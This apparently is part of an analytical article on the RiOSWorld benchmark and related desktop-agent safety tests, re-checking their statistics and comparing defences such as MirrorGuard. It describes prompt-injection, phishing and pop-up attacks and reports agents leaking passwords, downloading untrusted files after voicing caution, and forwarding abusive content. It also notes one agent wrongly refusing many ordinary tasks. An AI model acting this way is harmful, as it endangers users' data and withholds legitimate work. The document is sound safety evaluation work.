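In the table, 261 of the 829 runs with a risky intention failed, or about 31 percent. The reported average implies 849 such runs, but using that total also gives about 31 percent.

With this correction, an agent that tried to do something risky succeeded about two times in three, so incompetence was a weaker safeguard than the paper suggests. Most attempts at harmful social media posts and password leaks failed, but very few attempts to click on misleading text did.

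In six of the 130 combinations of general model and category, the completion rate is higher than the intention rate. The largest difference is for Qwen2.5-VL on Induced Text, with 68.8 percent completion and 53.1 percent intention. If both rates cover the same runs, the agent clicked where the text directed in at least 15.7 percent of them without the judge flagging an intention to do so. The judge may have missed the intention because a single click completes the risk in this task.

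### Checking the totals

The overall intention rate of 84.93 percent is the equally weighted average of the 13 category rates in the preprint by Yang and colleagues, not the share of all trajectories. They kept this figure in the NeurIPS version, although they had revised the user-originated categories. The average across the revised categories is 85.7 percent with equal weights, or 87.2 percent when weighted by number of tasks.

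The reported completion total of 59.64 percent is harder to reproduce. Weighting categories equally gives about 57 percent with the preprint's categories and 58.6 percent with the new ones. Weighting the new categories by their number of tasks gives 59.9 percent. The reported total lies within this range, so the main finding does not depend on the method of averaging.

The paper gives the Privacy Leakage average as 58.8 percent, but it should be 71.6, which makes the category considerably worse than the paper suggests. The NeurIPS text also gives rates of 95.7 and 86.6 percent for Web Over-Trust and Privacy Leakage. Those figures belonged to the preprint's Web category and match neither of the new categories.

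Missing runs create a larger uncertainty. UI-TARS's completion rate of 41.7 percent for Phishing Email cannot come from all 32 tasks, because 13 unsafe runs would give 40.6 percent and 14 would give 43.8 percent. The rate matches 5 out of 12 or 10 out of 24, so at least eight runs are missing. UI-TARS's rate of 26.3 percent for Harmful OS Operation matches only 5 out of 19, though the category has 30 tasks. Operator's two rates for Web Over-Trust match only 8 and 3 out of 11, though that category has 21 tasks.

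The general models are also missing scores for some runs, which exaggerates the difference between intention and completion in Social Media Ethics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's intention rate of 95.2 percent must be 20 out of 21, while its completion rate of 23.3 percent must be 7 out of 30. If all seven completed risks were among the 21 runs that the judge scored for intention, the completion rate for those runs would be 33 percent, which is still far below 95.2 percent but reduces the difference by about ten points.

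Yang and colleagues do not mention dropping any runs. Technical failures are one possible cause of the missing runs. On the OSWorld project page, Xie and colleagues say testers may leave out eight tasks that need manual set-up. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, describes websites that blocked agents, required CAPTCHAs or changed their layout. RiOSWorld could have had similar problems. If technical failures were more common in harder or slower tasks, the remaining runs are not a fair sample, and two agents' rates for the same category may be based on different tasks.

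In the NeurIPS checklist, Yang and colleagues answered "Yes" to a question about whether they reported error bars or similar information, but their results tables have none. A rough 95 percent margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* tasks is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points for a rate of 50 percent on 33 tasks, and about 4 points for a rate of 60 percent on all 492. With each category weighted equally, the overall completion rates of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fall between 61.9 and 64.6 percent, too close to rank. The difference between GPT-4o mini, at 70.3 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL, at 43.8 percent, is much too large to be sampling noise.

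## How RiOSWorld compares with other safety tests for agents

Yang and colleagues compare RiOSWorld with 16 earlier benchmarks. For each one they give the platform, the number of risky examples and the number of risk categories, and they answer four yes-or-no questions. Do programmed checks score the agent while it works? Can the agent take in images? Does the environment have a live internet connection? Does it support dynamic threats? Grouped by platform, the comparison looks like this:

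| Platform | Benchmarks | Examples in each | Live internet | Dynamic threats | Categories in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "QA format" | InjecAgent, ToolSword, R-Judge, ASB, Agent-SafetyBench, Environmental Distractions | 400 to 2,000 | No | No | 4 to 10 |
| Simulated tools | ToolEmu, AgentHarm, AgentDojo | 110 to 629 | No | No | 4 to 11 |
| Web browser | SafeArena, ST-WebAgentBench, EIA, WASP, VisualWebArena-Adv | 84 to 250 | No | No | 1 to 5 |
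| Simulated phone | MobileSafetyBench | 80 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Virtual machine | Attacking Popup | 122 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Virtual machine | RiOSWorld | 492 | Yes | Yes | 13 |

Attacking Popup, the earlier study of pop-up attacks, also gets four yeses, so it had already tested desktop agents with live internet and dynamic threats. RiOSWorld has four times as many examples and covers 13 categories instead of one. Five of the 16 benchmarks have more examples than RiOSWorld, and AgentHarm has nearly as many categories, at 11, but none of these six gives the agent a whole computer to operate.

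The label "QA format" (question and answer) is loose. Yang and colleagues apply it to seven benchmarks in their text, but their table lists three of them under other platforms. An agent that calls simulated tools does more than answer questions, even if it can't cause real damage. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes this older group more fairly as "textual or tool-simulated".

Yang and colleagues also chose the criteria, and different criteria can put a different benchmark ahead. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* introduces a benchmark called OS-Blind and compares it with 17 others, including RiOSWorld, in a table. RiOSWorld meets every yes-or-no criterion in the table except the one requiring all user instructions to be harmless. OS-Blind is the only benchmark that meets them all.

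The number of categories is a weak criterion because it depends on how finely the builders divide their tasks. Neither table has a column for whether people checked the judge's verdicts or whether another laboratory could reproduce the results.

### Where other tests look for harm

Three other desktop benchmarks appeared within weeks of the RiOSWorld preprint. OS-Harm covers harmful requests, instructions planted by an attacker, and the agent's own mistakes. VPI-Bench focuses on planted instructions that the agent sees on the screen. RedTeamCUA also tests planted instructions, in tasks that combine websites with a desktop. It reports attempted attacks separately from successful ones, much as RiOSWorld separates intention from completion.

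The two 2026 benchmarks start from harmless requests. In OS-Blind, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a scam email, or in the result of the task, such as sending a confidential document to an outsider. OSGuard has no attacker. It adds files, settings or records that the agent should leave alone, so that the quickest way to finish an ordinary job does some damage. For example, an agent asked to clear the browsing history for one website might clear the entire history.

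*OSGuard* and *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* each tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the latter also ran it on OS-Harm and VPI-Bench. This gives unsafe rates for one model on four tests, in percent:

| Benchmark | Source of harm | Tasks | Scoring | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | Harmful requests, planted instructions, the agent's mistakes | 150 | LLM judge | 9.0 |
| OSGuard | Unsafe shortcuts in ordinary tasks | 45 | Programmed checks | 37.8 |
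| VPI-Bench | Planted instructions on the screen | 306 (216 used here) | LLM judge | 65.3 |
| OS-Blind | Dangerous surroundings or results after a harmless request | 300 | LLM judge with notes on each task; click position for pop-ups | 73.0 |
| RedTeamCUA | Planted instructions across web and desktop | 864 | Attempts and successes | – |
| RiOSWorld | Harmful or careless requests, dangers on the screen | 492 | LLM judge for intention, programmed checks for completion | – |

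The last two benchmarks appeared before the model did.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* argues that tests with openly harmful requests, including RiOSWorld's user-originated tasks, mostly measure whether a model refuses, and that newer models increasingly do. When the paper's own harmless instructions were rewritten as openly malicious ones, attacks succeeded much less often. This supports its argument in the case of well-aligned models, but refusals still fail far more often in some RiOSWorld categories than in others. In *MirrorGuard*'s rerun of RiOSWorld on Claude Sonnet 4, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 13.6 percent of the office tasks, 62.0 percent of the image-editing tasks and 82.8 percent of the social media tasks.

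A second criticism, from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, is that some pop-ups in RiOSWorld and Attacking Popup stay open even after the agent clicks the close icon. An agent that correctly tries to close one then fails repeatedly, which inflates the measured success of the attack. Yang and colleagues blame inaccurate clicks instead. Both could be true, and either would make the pop-up results a poor measure of whether an agent was fooled.

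### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears eight times more dangerous on OS-Blind than on OS-Harm because the tests contain different dangers and define harm differently. OS-Blind requires a concrete harmful outcome, so an agent that opens a phishing site but submits nothing counts as safe. In RiOSWorld, reaching a certain web address can be enough to count as completing the risk.

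The number of attempts matters too. OS-Blind gives an agent three runs at each task and counts the task as a successful attack if any of them causes harm. If an agent causes harm with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

An agent with a 40 percent chance of harm per run would score 78.4 percent under this rule. Repeated runs of the same task usually have similar outcomes, so the real effect is smaller, but it always raises the rate. RiOSWorld's published rates are consistent with a single run per task.

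*OSGuard* calculates its rate on a different base, using only tasks that the agent could complete in their original form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore reached the user's goal in all 45 tasks, but it also broke a safety condition in 17 of them (37.8 percent). This may be more worrying than a higher rate on a test full of attacks, because a capable agent was doing ordinary work and nobody was trying to trick it. However, with only 45 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

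The judges also differ in how well they were tested. OS-Blind's judge agreed very closely with human experts, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.945 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.864 for a system that combines several models. RiOSWorld has no such figure for its judge.

### Rerunning RiOSWorld on newer agents

*MirrorGuard*, from January 2026, reuses RiOSWorld the most extensively. It describes a defence in which a 7-billion-parameter model reads the agent's reasoning before each action and rewrites it if it looks unsafe. The agent then chooses its action based on the corrected reasoning, so it can sometimes continue the task in a safer way instead of stopping.

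The researchers tested six agents on 11 categories of RiOSWorld, with and without this defence. The table gives the unsafe rates in percent. The judge's averages don't match the category results in the paper's appendix, so the brackets after each average show the equally weighted mean of those results.

| Agent | Judge, undefended | Judge, defended | Programmed checks, undefended | Programmed checks, defended |
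|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.9 (77.0) | 7.7 (8.6) | 48.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7 (80.4) | 8.4 (9.0) | 43.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.3 (75.2) | 6.3 (7.3) | 37.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 (58.9) | 14.5 (14.9) | 41.3 | 14.5 |
| GUI-Owl | 57.1 (73.8) | 19.2 (24.3) | 33.8 | 10.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 66.5 (83.9) | 13.0 (17.9) | 36.0 | 7.3 |

For the undefended agents, the reported averages are 12 to 17 points too low, and weighting the categories by their number of tasks doesn't remove the difference. The 11 categories in the appendix also differ from those in the NeurIPS paper. For instance, none of them clearly corresponds to Note Injection. The defence has a large effect with either way of averaging.

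Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour according to the judge, but it ranked in the middle on the programmed checks. The two measures disagree most on tasks with files from unknown sources, where the judge rated 9.5 percent of runs unsafe and the checks recorded a completed risky action in 66.7 percent. Either the model expressed caution and then downloaded the file anyway, or one of the measures is wrong. *MirrorGuard* uses the judge's figures for its main results and does not discuss the disagreement.

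Two of the six models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, were also in the original study, which allows a rough test of whether RiOSWorld's results are reproducible. GPT-4.1's results often differed between the two studies. It completed 93.3 percent of the harmful system operations in Yang and colleagues' study, but 23.3 percent in the rerun. Its completion rate for malicious code fell from 75.0 to 16.7 percent, while its rate for pop-ups rose from 14.0 to 46.0 percent. Its intention rates for system operations were almost the same, at 96.7 and 93.3 percent.

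Sampling noise alone can't explain differences this large. The rerun used GPT-4.1 in a framework that makes the agent write out a thought before each action, whereas the original prompt asked for a short reflection and code. That may have changed how the agent carried out the tasks, and the programmed checks may have missed harm done in a new way. Whatever the cause, a RiOSWorld score depends on the set-up as much as on the model. Comparisons within one study, such as the same agent with and without a defence, are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

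### How far the defence carries over

*MirrorGuard* used no RiOSWorld tasks in training, but its defence was designed to cover the types of risk in RiOSWorld and OS-Harm. For example, one of the four responses the defence learned is to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user. Success on those two benchmarks therefore doesn't show how well it handles other dangers.

OS-Blind is a harder test. With the defence in place, UI-TARS-1.5 had an unsafe rate of 1.8 percent on OS-Harm and 13.0 percent on RiOSWorld, but 52.3 percent on OS-Blind. EvoCUA-8B, an agent that *MirrorGuard* did not include, had a rate of 16.0 percent on OS-Blind with the same defence, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. *MirrorGuard* reported an average false refusal rate of 5.13 percent for its own six agents on a similar set of 39 tasks.

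A low refusal rate shows that the defence seldom stops the agent, but the agent may still fail its tasks. With the defence, the six agents completed an average of 5.13 percent of those 39 tasks, and two completed none. *MirrorGuard* explains that it measured refusals because agents already failed most of the tasks within the 15-step limit. These results give little evidence of how the defence would affect an agent good enough for people to use.

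Adding a guardrail to a more capable agent helped far less in *OSGuard*. Gemini 3 Pro checked each action that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed and could send it back for revision. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 of the 45 tasks. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A dangerous action is hard to recognize when the only sign of danger is a file or setting that the user never mentioned.

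### The cost of a live mailbox

*MirrorGuard* left out both phishing categories, which together make up 88 of RiOSWorld's 254 environmental tasks. The researchers dropped Phishing Email because it depends on a live Gmail account. If an agent deletes a message during one run, the next agent won't find it, and restoring it reliably takes manual work or extra software. The researchers concluded that this rules out reproducible testing on a large scale.

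The mailbox is on Google's servers, so resetting the virtual machine does not reset it. Two agents given the same phishing task may therefore start with different inboxes. This problem results from live internet access, which Yang and colleagues count as a strength.

OS-Blind uses a simulated Gmail, partly because Google's login checks make live accounts hard to automate. It also uses recreated phishing websites, since real ones soon disappear. Its comparison with VPI-Bench leaves out the browser tasks because they need a Google Drive login. A simulated mailbox can't reproduce every warning and filter of a real mail service, but it starts in the same state every time, which probably matters more for comparing agents.

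*MirrorGuard* excluded Phishing Web for a different reason. It objects that the pages are local copies of legitimate sites, that only the web address shows that they are fraudulent, and that the agent often starts on the page. An agent that clicks on something may therefore have had no fair chance to notice the fraud. Yang and colleagues, however, write that they altered the copied pages and that agents ignored the browser's "Not secure" label. The objection still has force, because that label shows only that the connection is unencrypted, not that the page is fraudulent.

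### More capable agents

Computer-use agents have become much better at ordinary tasks since the original study. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly these agents work, several leading models now score above humans on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. No one seems to have published RiOSWorld results for the leading models of late 2026.

Greater skill could raise agents' risk completion rate even if they become no more willing to take risks. In RiOSWorld's original results, agents showed a risky intention in about 829 of every 1,000 runs and completed a risk in 568 of those. They also completed a risk in 28 runs without any apparent intention, which brought the overall completion rate to about 60 percent. If they had completed a risk in 90 percent of the 829 runs, or 746, the overall rate would have been about 77 percent. This illustration assumes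 that nothing else about the agents changes.

Skill can also help an agent recognise a trap. On OS-Blind's pop-up tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for the attack 94 percent of the time, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 did so 44 percent of the time. Opus often recognised that a dialog box was not a real part of the browser and dismissed it. But on 79 of the 300 tasks, both models caused harm in all three runs. In some of these, Opus recognised abusive content and forwarded it anyway, apparently because it treated passing on a message as different from writing one.

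When the two Claude models refused an OS-Blind task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered after starting the task. If newer models behave the same way, they will still have difficulty with RiOSWorld's dynamic threats, which appear partway through a task.

*Beyond Task Completion* tested how skill relates to safety by training a 9-billion-parameter model. Training for task success alone did not make the agent reliably better at avoiding attacks. The researchers then added training examples of refusing harmful requests and working around hazards, followed by more practice on ordinary tasks. The agent then completed 54.17 percent of the tasks in OSWorld and avoided harm on 64.30 percent of those in OS-Blind. Four of the five hazards in its training tasks (pop-ups, misleading text, phishing pages and malicious notes) also appear in RiOSWorld. But the researchers,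 most of them at the laboratory that built RiOSWorld, used OS-Blind for their main safety test.
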